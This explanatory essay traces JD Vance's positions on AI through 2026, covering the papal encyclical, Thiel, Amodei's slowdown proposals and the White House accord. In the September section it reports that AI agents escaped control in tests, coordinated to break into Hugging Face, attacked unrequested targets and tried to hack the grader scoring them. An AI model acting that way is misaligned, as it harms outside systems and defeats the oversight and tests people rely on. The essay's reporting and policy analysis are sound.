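### What Leo XIV wrote about AI

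An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Pope Leo XIV signed his first on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his defence of workers during the Industrial Revolution. The Vatican published the new encyclical ten days later. Counts of its length range from 35,000 to 42,000 words.

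In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) starts from the claim that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Vance had compared AI to a sword, which is good or bad depending on who holds it. For Leo, much depends on decisions people make before anyone uses the technology. Vance's worry about teenagers and chatbots fits Leo's account better than the sword comparison, because a company that trains a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking has built the harm into the product.

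Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel wanted a tower that would reach the heavens, while the people of Jerusalem rebuilt their ruined walls together. He says the choice is between these two ways of building, not between accepting and rejecting technology. Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who spoke at the launch, told Politico Magazine that the letter would frustrate people who want unlimited profit and competition, and would seem a little too optimistic to radical pessimists.

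On regulation, Leo writes that it is not enough to "invoke ethics in the abstract". In a passage that PBS NewsHour quoted, he asks for "robust legal frameworks", oversight by independent bodies and users who understand the technology. He also expects politicians to live up to their responsibility, and adds that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". This applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors, since a company that trains a model to behave well still decides what behaving well means. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, who was at the Vatican to hear it, agreed that AI companies needed critics who did not share their incentives, and said that nobody had a mechanism for sharing the gains of AI across the world.

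On work, Leo says that the pursuit of greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". This puts a duty on employers whatever the technology turns out to do, though it does not forbid them to automate a task. Vance had answered fears about jobs with a forecast that AI would make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank staff. If he is right, companies will seldom face the choice Leo describes. Unlike Leo, though, Vance had not addressed what companies owe their workers if the forecast is wrong.

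Christopher Hale, who writes Letters from Leo, a left-leaning newsletter about the pope, says the encyclical devotes more space to war than to economics. Catholics have long judged wars by just war theory, which sets strict conditions for the moral use of force. *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Leo calls the theory "outdated", partly because of AI. He wants "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare and says that humanity has better tools than force, such as diplomacy and forgiveness. At the launch he said that AI needed to be "disarmed" and that he had chosen the strong word deliberately. Hale thought the pope regarded wars fought by machines against people as an even greater atrocity than wars between people.

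The letter divided the American right much as the moratorium on state AI laws had. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "a deeply anti-American screed in favor of technocratic regulation". Sacks warned that governments would gain sweeping power over AI in the name of safety and end up with an Orwellian surveillance state. But Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative group, expected the letter to give Catholics in Washington a basis for arguing about AI. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies both parties, thought the religious right could offset the "unbridled accelerationist right".

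Vance needs both groups if he runs for president in 2028. Hale said Vance was courting the Silicon Valley right "who got him to the dance" while trying to keep the Catholic right. Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI and media company and has studied early Christian history, thought President Trump was the bigger obstacle because his AI policy was so unsettled.

### What Vance said about the letter

At the briefing on 19 May, before the letter was published, Vance predicted that it would be "a very, very important document". He expected to agree with some of its insights and perhaps not with others. Stephen Schneck, a Catholic activist and ally of Joe Biden, saw this as an attempt to "inoculate himself" against the sharper parts. That may be so, but the remark was also reasonable given that Vance could not yet have read the letter.

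Vance discussed the letter further in an NBC News interview published on 26 May, the day after it came out. He said he had read "bits and pieces" of it and some of the press coverage. "What I read of it sounds very profound," he said, and he called it the sort of thing one would hope for from a leader of the Church. Headlines that described him as calling the whole letter profound omitted that he was praising only what he had read.

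Vance endorsed none of Leo's demands on AI companies or on the governments that regulate them. In the published remarks he did not mention legal frameworks, independent oversight or the duty to protect jobs. He came closest to a specific point on war, saying that new technologies meant "you have to update 'just war' doctrine". He had invoked that doctrine in April, after Trump criticised Leo for opposing the war with Iran, and a bishop had responded with a statement defending Church teaching without naming Vance. He did not say whether the update should tighten limits on force, as Leo wanted. He said only that the principles of morality never change while their application does, and a government could use that to justify looser limits as easily as tighter ones.

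Vance was warmer about the Church's role in general. He said that AI raised profound questions about how people deal with each other, what skills they need for work and how they fight wars, and that the Church was the best leader to think them through. Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "if we make it through this successfully", it will be in large part because of the Church's moral leadership. The "if" suggests more doubt than he showed in Paris, where he had talked as though only timidity could spoil the AI future.

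Vance had told Douthat in 2025 that the Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to provide moral leadership on AI. Leo had now provided some, and part of his message was that politicians must not abdicate their responsibility, which left much of the question with politicians like Vance. In the remarks NBC published, Vance did not say that he disagreed with Leo about regulation, as Catholics may, or that the administration was already doing what Leo asked.

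### Thiel on stagnation and the Antichrist

Thiel's view of AI grows out of the complaint about stagnation he made at Yale in 2011. He argues that since about 1970 there has been rapid progress in computing but very little in the physical world, including transport, energy and the treatment of diseases such as dementia. He thinks this is dangerous because people expect to live better than their parents, and when an economy stops growing they can do so only by taking from each other.

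A month after Vance's interview in Rome, Thiel told Douthat on the same podcast that AI might turn out to be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. That is a large change, but far smaller than the one *AI 2027* describes. Thiel still wanted people to press ahead with AI, because he saw little else that could end the stagnation.

In the New Testament, the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ, and later Christian tradition often makes him the ruler of the whole world. Thiel thinks someone could gain that much power today because people would give it to him out of fear. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each cause a catastrophe, and a ban on a dangerous technology fails if one country ignores it. He therefore expects frightened people to ask for an authority that can enforce the ban everywhere. If that authority became a tyranny, nobody could escape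 it. Thiel likes to quote St Paul's line that people will be saying "peace and safety" just before destruction comes.

In his 2026 Rome lectures, Thiel reportedly suggested that the Antichrist was likely to be a luddite who wants to slow or stop progress. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, replied with an essay whose English title was "The American Heresy: Should We Burn Peter Thiel?"

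Someone who does not share Thiel's religion can still take his argument seriously. He claims that a totalitarian world state is also an existential risk, and that people who worry about the other existential risks tend to overlook it. He does not claim that the technologies are safe. Enforcing a halt in AI development could well require governments to monitor how people use large numbers of computers, and a government might keep those powers and use them for other purposes.

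The weak step in Thiel's argument is from a shared rule to a world government. Countries already limit nuclear weapons through treaties, and the inspectors who check on them do not govern anyone. Thiel also says less about the power that an unrestrained race might create. Even in the better ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee ends up with power, and it does not need a global regulator to get it. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services. In 2025, Douthat raised a related objection with him, that an Antichrist might find the tools he invests in very useful. Thiel denied that he was building anything of the kind.

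### Where Leo and Thiel disagree

Stokes pointed out that the pope and Thiel both fear that AI will centralise power. Leo illustrates this fear with the tower of Babel, and Thiel with a world state. They disagree about who is likely to centralise it. Leo worries about the few companies and countries that control the technology and looks to law and independent oversight to restrain them, while Thiel suspects that the overseers would be the ones to centralise power.

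He has some grounds for suspecting Rome in particular. In 2009 Pope Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority" to manage the global economy, disarmament and migration, among other things. But a national parliament could provide the oversight Leo asks for in the passage on legal frameworks. Leo also doesn't fit the description of a luddite. Hale said the pope regards AI as inevitable and wants to find good people to work with, which is presumably why Olah was invited.

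The two men also start from different harms. Leo begins with workers who lose their jobs and civilians who die in wars, and he warns of "new forms of slavery". Thiel begins with the growth that never happened, whose victims, such as patients for whom nobody has found a treatment, are harder to identify. A government could act on both concerns, for example by restricting autonomous weapons while speeding up medical research. The two men conflict over measures that protect workers or civilians by slowing AI as a whole. Leo could accept such a slowdown, while Thiel thinks the people who ask for it are the greater danger.

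### How far Vance follows Thiel

Vance follows Thiel on stagnation. In Rome he credited Thiel, in part, with the contrast between lightly regulated software and heavily regulated physical industry. He also shares Thiel's impatience with fear. Thiel might have made the same complaint about "safetyism" or given the same warning Vance gave in Paris, that caution could deprive the world of an industrial revolution.

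Thiel mainly fears a government that grows too strong by promising safety. Vance instead worried in 2025 about lonely teenagers, hacked banks and AI controlled by Beijing, and he was prepared to use the state against at least the last of these. He did not mention Thiel's luddite Antichrist in any of his remarks on AI that spring, but he came closer to the idea in September, when he warned of "one-world governance".

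Vance and Thiel openly differ on the pope, if a report about Thiel is accurate. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet* relays a claim by Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, that Thiel told Vance to ignore the pope's moral advice, including on AI. Gizmodo, which calls Thiel a "billionaire weirdo", is not neutral either. In June, Vance told Douthat that he had heard people say you can just ignore the pope, and added, "I've never taken that attitude." In his new book, *Communion*, he complains that too many American Catholics fail to show the papacy proper deference. He therefore rejected such advice in principle, but praising the pope on AI without changing anything leads to the same policy as ignoring him.

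Shared language is good evidence of Thiel's influence when Vance names him as the source, as he did with software and physical industry, but weaker evidence when many other people were using the same words. Sacks's objection to the encyclical is Thiel's argument about the Antichrist without the theology, and Vance could have picked up a distrust of safety rules from Sacks, Marc Andreessen or other Republican senators. The strongest evidence would be a case where Vance sided with Thiel against his own party and president, and nothing he said about AI in the spring or summer of 2026 shows this. On the available record, Thiel gave Vance a way of thinking about economic decline, while the AI policy could have come from several people at once.

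### The second interview with Douthat

Vance returned to Douthat's *Interesting Times* in June 2026 to talk about *Communion* and about a peace deal with Iran that he had helped to negotiate. The edited transcript, published on 18 June as *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, contains no discussion of AI, which is surprising three weeks after the encyclical and a year after he and Douthat had discussed *AI 2027*. Several of his answers still help to explain his earlier remarks on AI.

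Vance said he gives Trump his honest opinion in private, and noted that he was the only person in the cabinet Trump could not fire. Once Trump decides, Vance said, his own job is to make the policy succeed, and he thought it would be wrong to "whine publicly" about it. He had not always followed this rule, as in June 2025 he aired his doubts about the moratorium in Trump's own budget bill. But if he generally keeps to it, his public defence of the administration's balance on AI is weak evidence of what he tells Trump. He may have supported the abandoned executive order, opposed it or stayed out of the argument.

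Vance also said that Leo's job is to preach the Gospel and say how he thinks the government is doing, while his own is to apply moral principles for the American people and weigh competing interests. He said this "will inevitably lead to some conflict". This fairly explains why a Catholic politician may reject a pope's advice, but he still has to say which interests outweigh it. On AI, Vance had named only innovation and the race with other countries.

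Vance's defence of the Iran deal bears on his doubts about a pause in AI development. In 2025 he had worried that China would carry on if America stopped. In 2026 he defended an agreement with a government he trusted even less, arguing that it did not depend on trust. "People break contracts," he said. Iran had agreed to destroy its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would release the economic benefits only as it saw Iran keep its word. He compared this to a dial that each side turns up as the other does.

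Vance did not himself compare the Iran deal with an agreement on AI, and the comparison has limits. A stockpile of uranium is easier to inspect than a research programme, and Vance said he was dealing with Iran at its weakest, which could not be said of China. But he clearly accepts that a country can make a deal with an adversary who may cheat, provided it can check compliance and has something to withhold. An agreement on AI would need to meet the same two conditions, and there is no sign that he had begun to consider how it could.

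### Jobs and the missing policy

On 21 June, three days after the interview, *The Atlantic* published an article on Vance's ideas about AI. *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how those ideas might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, was not surprised that the administration had no plan. He said that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for the effects of AI on the workforce.

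Persily's remark partly defends Vance, who can hardly be blamed for lacking what nobody else has. It is a weaker defence of a government that had promised workers "a seat at the table" in Paris sixteen months earlier. The AI Action Plan provides for retraining and research, but these would not give officials a way to respond if new jobs did not appear.

Vance had told Douthat that month that the administration was restoring the dignity of middle-class work through trade, tax and family policy. He credited these policies with raising wages, though he conceded that the Iran war had pushed up inflation. He left AI out of this account, although he had told NBC in May that it raised profound questions about the skills people would need. If he believed that, any plan for the middle class should address those questions.

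Vance also told Douthat that he did not appreciate critics of the Iran deal who offered no alternative. The same standard applies to his own record on AI, where he had spent two years criticising other people's proposals, often with good arguments. Anton Leicht had at least suggested an alternative for young workers, a subsidy for companies that hire them, which would have suited a politician who wanted to help workers without slowing the technology down.

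## The call for a slowdown and Vance's answer, September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said their industry should slow down and governments should help it do so. Vance had distrusted such requests since his time in the Senate, but this one followed a summer in which AI systems had broken into other people's computers. He answered in a series of interviews over about ten days. He told the companies to stop if they believed they were building a monster, and he objected to most of their proposals for slowing down together.

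### The summer's incidents and Amodei's essay

OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents during tests that summer. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An independent researcher said they had started looking for weaknesses in the site almost two months before the attack, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, whose report draws on the *Guardian*.

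In July, employees of AI companies called for an international effort to make a slowdown possible. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on preventing misaligned models, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon later admitted that he found it very hard to convey concrete scenarios in which AI kills everyone, which is a weakness in a warning meant to change policy.

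On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. They did little damage, but he thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

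Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how it trains its models and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledged that their compliance would be hard to verify. The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, because no company can rely on a competitor's promise to slow down unless someone can tell whether the competitor breaks it.

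He wanted companies to keep training models rather than pause, but to take enough time to make them safe. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from studying them. Now he believed researchers could use an extra year or two well. He didn't want China to catch up in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and better protection against the theft of models.

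Sam Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call too. Elon Musk's support was more qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make misuse harder but would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before release.

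### "A bit of a Trojan horse"

On Monday 14 September, reporters asked Vance about the calls for a slowdown. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) gives the fullest account of his answer. He said that AI had obvious risks and benefits, but that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", which looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". On the weekend's calls for a pause, he said that the administration was concerned but wanted to "regulate smartly", and he repeated Trump's view that China was in a long-term race with the United States. When reporters pressed him on whether people should be frightened, he replied, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026).

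They also asked whether Congress or the administration should lead. Vance said that ideally the two would agree on any regulatory regime, so that it would last. He did not commit to any rule, but his emphasis was different from in Paris, where he had warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He now talked as though some regulation might come and the argument was about how good it would be.

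Vance did not tell the reporters what he thought was hidden in the Trojan horse, but he explained it the same day in an interview with the *New York Post*, which Arvinte (2026) relays in Romanian in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*. He feared regulation that would shield the companies from antitrust law or let them behave like a cartel, and said he would oppose it.

This objection is sharper than the one Vance made in Paris because it applies to a particular part of Amodei's plan. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may well break antitrust law, which is presumably why Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. A shared limit could also protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company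 ahead was Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but doubted that the industry should police itself.

But if the companies can't be trusted to limit their own pace, the obvious alternative is for Congress to set the limit. Companies that obey a law don't have to agree on anything with their competitors, so they need no antitrust exemption. Amodei also wanted legislation, and suggested voluntary coordination in parallel because laws take time to pass. Vance's warning about cartels is a good reason to distrust voluntary coordination, but not a reason to reject legislation, and it may even be a reason to pass it sooner.

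In the *Post* interview, Vance also said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and did not believe that robots would take every job. He was far more worried about inequality, surveillance technology and a slow loss of privacy. He thought there was a strong argument that the fortunes made in the Industrial Revolution, and the gap they opened between rich and poor, had led to fascism and communism in Europe.

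Vance's point about inequality is hard to reconcile with his optimism about jobs. He had promised workers for a year and a half that AI would raise their wages. If he also thinks a technological revolution can widen the wealth gap enough to bring down governments, a forecast of higher wages is not an adequate response, and Arvinte reports no other remedy from him.

"No evidence" is too strong a claim about extinction. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can cooperate on an attack nobody ordered, which is one of the things that would have to be true for the fear of extinction to be justified. Those agents could not have killed anyone, though, and Amodei's fear of a hijacked internet is a forecast. One can accept the evidence and still think extinction very unlikely. Vance could have said so, but he went straight on to privacy.

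### The Frankenstein remarks

By 16 September Vance had said more, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* has the longest quotations. He asked why people at the frontier of AI were "throwing up their hands" over the Frankenstein they had built and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences against it. He said companies were "desperate" for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and were not getting them. He wanted AI developers to "look inward" and give companies those tools instead of asking the government for regulation.

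Vance was kinder about Amodei personally. He said that he didn't know Amodei well but had read everything he had said in the past couple of weeks, and that everyone Vance knew described Amodei as earnest. "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this."

Accepting that Amodei meant what he said was a large concession for Vance, who in Paris had urged governments to ask whether the people demanding rules stood to gain from them. He could no longer dismiss the warning because of who had given it. His concession also contradicted a charge from his own side. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture the year before, and that Amodei had replied by aligning himself with Vance.

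Sincerity doesn't prove Amodei right, though. Honest people can write rules that favour their own company, and a startup that loses its market to those rules is harmed whatever the intent. Vance could have accepted Amodei's motives and still opposed an antitrust exemption. The "Trojan horse" charge is harder to maintain if Amodei is sincere, because it implies deliberate deception. A week later Vance nevertheless warned against "regulatory capture" again, in an interview with the conservative host Steve Deace, though this time he was talking about technology companies in general.

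Amodei had proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while keeping the best chips from China. "One-world governance" describes this poorly, since rival governments have negotiated over weapons in much the same spirit without merging. The phrase is closer to the world authority that Thiel fears than to any of Amodei's three steps.

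### Whether one company can stop

Vance's advice to stop faces the problem he raised in Rome, when he wondered whether China would carry on if America paused. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google could carry on, and Anthropic would lose whatever influence it had over their behavior. If every American company stopped, the Chinese ones might not. A company that stops alone is in much the same position as the country that pauses alone in the two-country example, which gets the worst score.

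Congress can solve the problem of rivals at home by binding all American companies at once, but nobody can bind both the United States and China. At the summit, Vance told the companies not to come to the government for that solution. He had also warned them against anything like a cartel, and he rejected international governance. That left each company to stop by itself and hope the others would follow. His earlier remark to reporters on Monday that Congress and the White House might agree on rules was more useful to anyone who wanted the companies to slow down.

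In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, like Vance, he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He believed that companies could build AI safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He thought a careless company might build Frankenstein, but did not think he was doing so himself. His answer is coherent, although it leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own work is safe.

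To reduce the need for such trust, he outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would also have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The pace of frontier development as a whole would be subject to control.

Vance had a stronger case than his critics allowed. People are responsible for what they make, and "someone else would have built it" is a weak excuse for building something they believe might kill a great many people. Nobody would accept it from a chemist who made nerve gas. Some of Amodei's peers came close to agreeing. According to Antena 3, Altman criticised companies that offered to slow down or act responsibly only if others did so too. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its latest model, Muse, by several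 months to work on safety and security, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

So a company can be cautious alone, at least for a few months. Meta's delay is weak evidence for anything more, since the company postponed a release but kept developing models. Meta was also behind the leading companies, which have more to lose by waiting. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article on the essay, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up.

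Vance developed the point about responsibility in his interview with Deace, which Blaze Media published on 23 September in *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026). He said he got "a little worried" when technology companies announced "We've lost control", and that people had to keep these tools "subservient to human operators". He had left loss of control out of his Paris speech, and Douthat had needed to bring it up in Rome, but this time Vance raised it unprompted. He proposed to "hold the tech companies accountable" but did not say how.

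Lawsuits are one way to hold companies accountable, and Zuckerberg argued that liability already gave AI companies a strong incentive to prevent harm. This works as long as the company can pay. The month before, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. The botnet Amodei described could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company has little financial reason to care about the part of a loss that exceeds everything it owns, and no court can compensate people who are dead. For the worst harms, holding companies "accountable" would have to mean acting beforehand, for example through inspections or conditions for releasing a model.

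### Who gets the defensive tools

Wider access to defensive tools was the most practical of Vance's suggestions, because the companies could begin at once, without a treaty or a new law. Amodei himself expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. Better defences would help even against the swarm he fears, because agents that spread through software flaws could hijack fewer machines if the owners had already fixed those flaws.

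A model like Claude Mythos Preview helps thieves as well as defenders, and the defenders need more time. A bank's engineers have to write each repair, test it and install it on every machine, while a thief needs only one machine they have missed. If a developer gave the model to everyone on the same day, thieves might have the advantage for months. This is the security case for starting with a small group, preferably the people who maintain software that many others rely on, and letting in more users as the repairs spread. Each new customer also gives a spy or a dishonest employee another chance to get hold of the model.

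Vance and Anthropic may therefore agree on the goal and disagree only about how quickly to widen access and to whom. He may have been right that Anthropic was too slow, since a company that decides this alone can be overcautious or favour its own customers. But in the published quotations he didn't name any company that Anthropic had refused or discuss Anthropic's possible reasons. Someone also has to decide which applicants are really defenders, and Vance spoke as though the choice were simple. If he didn't trust Anthropic to make it, he could have suggested CAISI, the government body that tests advanced models.

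Defensive tools also cover only some of the dangers. They help against hacking, but they don't protect anyone from a disease designed with an AI model's help or show a company whether its own agents are deceiving it.

### Vance and Trump

Trump was blunter than his vice president. On 14 September he dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity as a "hoax", and he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). In another post, which Sunil quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, even though he called the danger a hoax.

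Antena 3 presents Vance's willingness to consider that AI might be a real risk as a break with Trump, but if it was one, it was small. Vance had told the *Post* that he saw no evidence for the claim that Trump called a hoax, which is a milder statement of the same opinion. His Frankenstein remark began with "if", and he did not say whether he thought the companies were building a Frankenstein.

Trump and Vance did differ about Amodei. Trump accused him of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", while Vance called him sincere. They also differed about Congress, which Vance wanted to agree on any rules, while Trump thought a clever president was enough. Vance had told Douthat in June that it would be wrong to complain in public once Trump had decided something, so even these small differences are worth noticing, though none of them changed what the administration did.

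### The dialogue with China

Vance's doubt in 2025 about a pause had been based on what China would do, and China's first response to Amodei seemed to support it. Alberto writes that Beijing called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. But Amodei had coupled his proposal with tighter controls on chips, which gave Beijing reason to be suspicious, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would answer a more even offer.

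Less than two weeks later, on 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The announcement followed Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, and the next exchange was due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

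Neither measure limits what either country may build. The governments may have discussed limits in private, but Amodei, who would have had good reason to welcome one, praised only the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation when he wrote about the agreement in November.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If agents escaped from a test at an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government unless someone called to explain. But a hotline works only when a country chooses to use it, so it would not expose a secret training run or resolve the question Vance asked in Rome. In the example with two countries, a hotline would not raise the chance of catching a cheat, although negotiators might begin to raise it through regular talks.

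Vance's view of the dialogue is unclear. He had not asked for talks with China in his reported remarks on AI earlier that month. On 14 September he told reporters that "we know that the Chinese are engaged in this long-term AI race", a view he attributed to Trump. He spoke with more certainty about China than he had in Rome sixteen months earlier, when he asked what China would do if America paused.

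If Vance had meant in 2025 that he would accept a pause once China did, he now had a place to find out whether China would. His words in September don't support that reading, but they don't refute it either, because nobody had offered him such a deal. His attack on "one-world governance" makes that reading less likely if he meant the phrase to cover any agreement with Beijing, but his own administration was soon discussing AI with Beijing.

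### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Most writers on AI had used the term for systems that far exceed human abilities. After the order, an official document on "Super Intelligence" might be about models already on sale.

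The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways", an evident response to the summer's incidents.
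2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Business Standard points out that it is not a new AI law. It provides for no common auditor or standard test, so one company could pass an easy audit and another fail a hard one. The signatories did write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

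Amodei got part of his first step. An auditor who visits to check a company's controls sees less than an evaluator who works there every day with an employee's access, but either is better than letting a company check itself. He did not get his second step, because the companies promised to meet and set safety standards but accepted no limit on how fast they improve their models.

Vance could find much to like in the accord. The signatories began from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to telling companies to look inward, and they asked for no antitrust exemption in the published terms. But the accord did not include the wider access to defensive tools that he had demanded two weeks earlier. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's talk of a hoax, since having a board committee watch for the danger implies that the companies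 take it seriously.

### The charge of positioning for 2028

Some critics thought Vance's doubts had more to do with the next presidential election than with AI. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called them a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. On this view, Vance keeps Trump's policy but changes the tone so that voters nervous about AI can believe he is on their side.

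Vance's remarks varied with his audience. Early that month he had told Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster, that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic", and said he would not be shocked if the Antichrist were already "walking among us". Vance seemed to suspect the people who build the technology, whereas Thiel expects to find the Antichrist among those who want to slow it down. Two weeks later, Vance talked to technology investors about cyber defence and the evils of world governance.

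Although politicians adapt to their listeners, some of Vance's concerns predated the campaign. He had worried about chatbots and children in 2024 and about artificial companions in 2025. Earlier in 2026 he had told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death". His defence of Amodei is also hard to explain as a tactic, because Trump had just mocked Amodei and few Republican primary voters were likely to reward Vance for vouching for him.

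Galbraith's argument is stronger on policy than on motives. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a politician is sincere about a belief that requires no sacrifice, and in September Vance did not back any law that his friends in the technology industry would have disliked. He came closest on data centres, the huge buildings full of computers on which AI runs. He told Deace that he did not want one built if local residents would have to pay more for electricity, and that operators should follow the administration's "taxpayer protection pledge". Companies that supply their own power would have to spend a lot of money on it, but this too was a pledge rather than a law, and it dealt with electricity bills, not AI models.

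## The midterm defeat and the Samford speech, October to December 2026

Five weeks after the White House accord, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They won in some Republican strongholds and took full control of at least five state governments where they had shared power, according to *Vance tells Republicans to ‘stop licking our wounds’ after losses*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The Straits Times. On 1 December Vance gave his first major speech since the defeat, at Samford University in Alabama. He warned that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves", but the only AI law he reportedly asked for was one to protect free speech.

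### Why the Republicans lost

The day after the election, Vance wrote on X that "the reason we lost is the war", meaning the war with Iran. According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he also wrote that pollsters aligned with his party had found four issues that strongly influenced voters. These were affordability, the Iran war, "America First" and relations with Israel, and did not include AI.

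A Gallup poll taken between 4 and 19 November also suggests that voters were unhappy about money. Blaze Media's *Vance’s 2028 soft launch* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents said recent price increases had caused them financial hardship. Only 18% were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and satisfaction among Republicans had fallen from 75% in January to 39%.

These figures don't measure whether AI affected the vote. Anger about data centres could still have influenced it, because electricity bills count towards affordability, and Vance had said in September that residents should not pay more for power because of a data centre. To find out, pollsters would have to ask voters about data centres directly, or compare towns that have them with similar towns that don't. Anton Leicht had predicted that politicians would study the polls after the midterms and decide they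 had to act on AI, but the four issues on Vance's list gave them little reason to.

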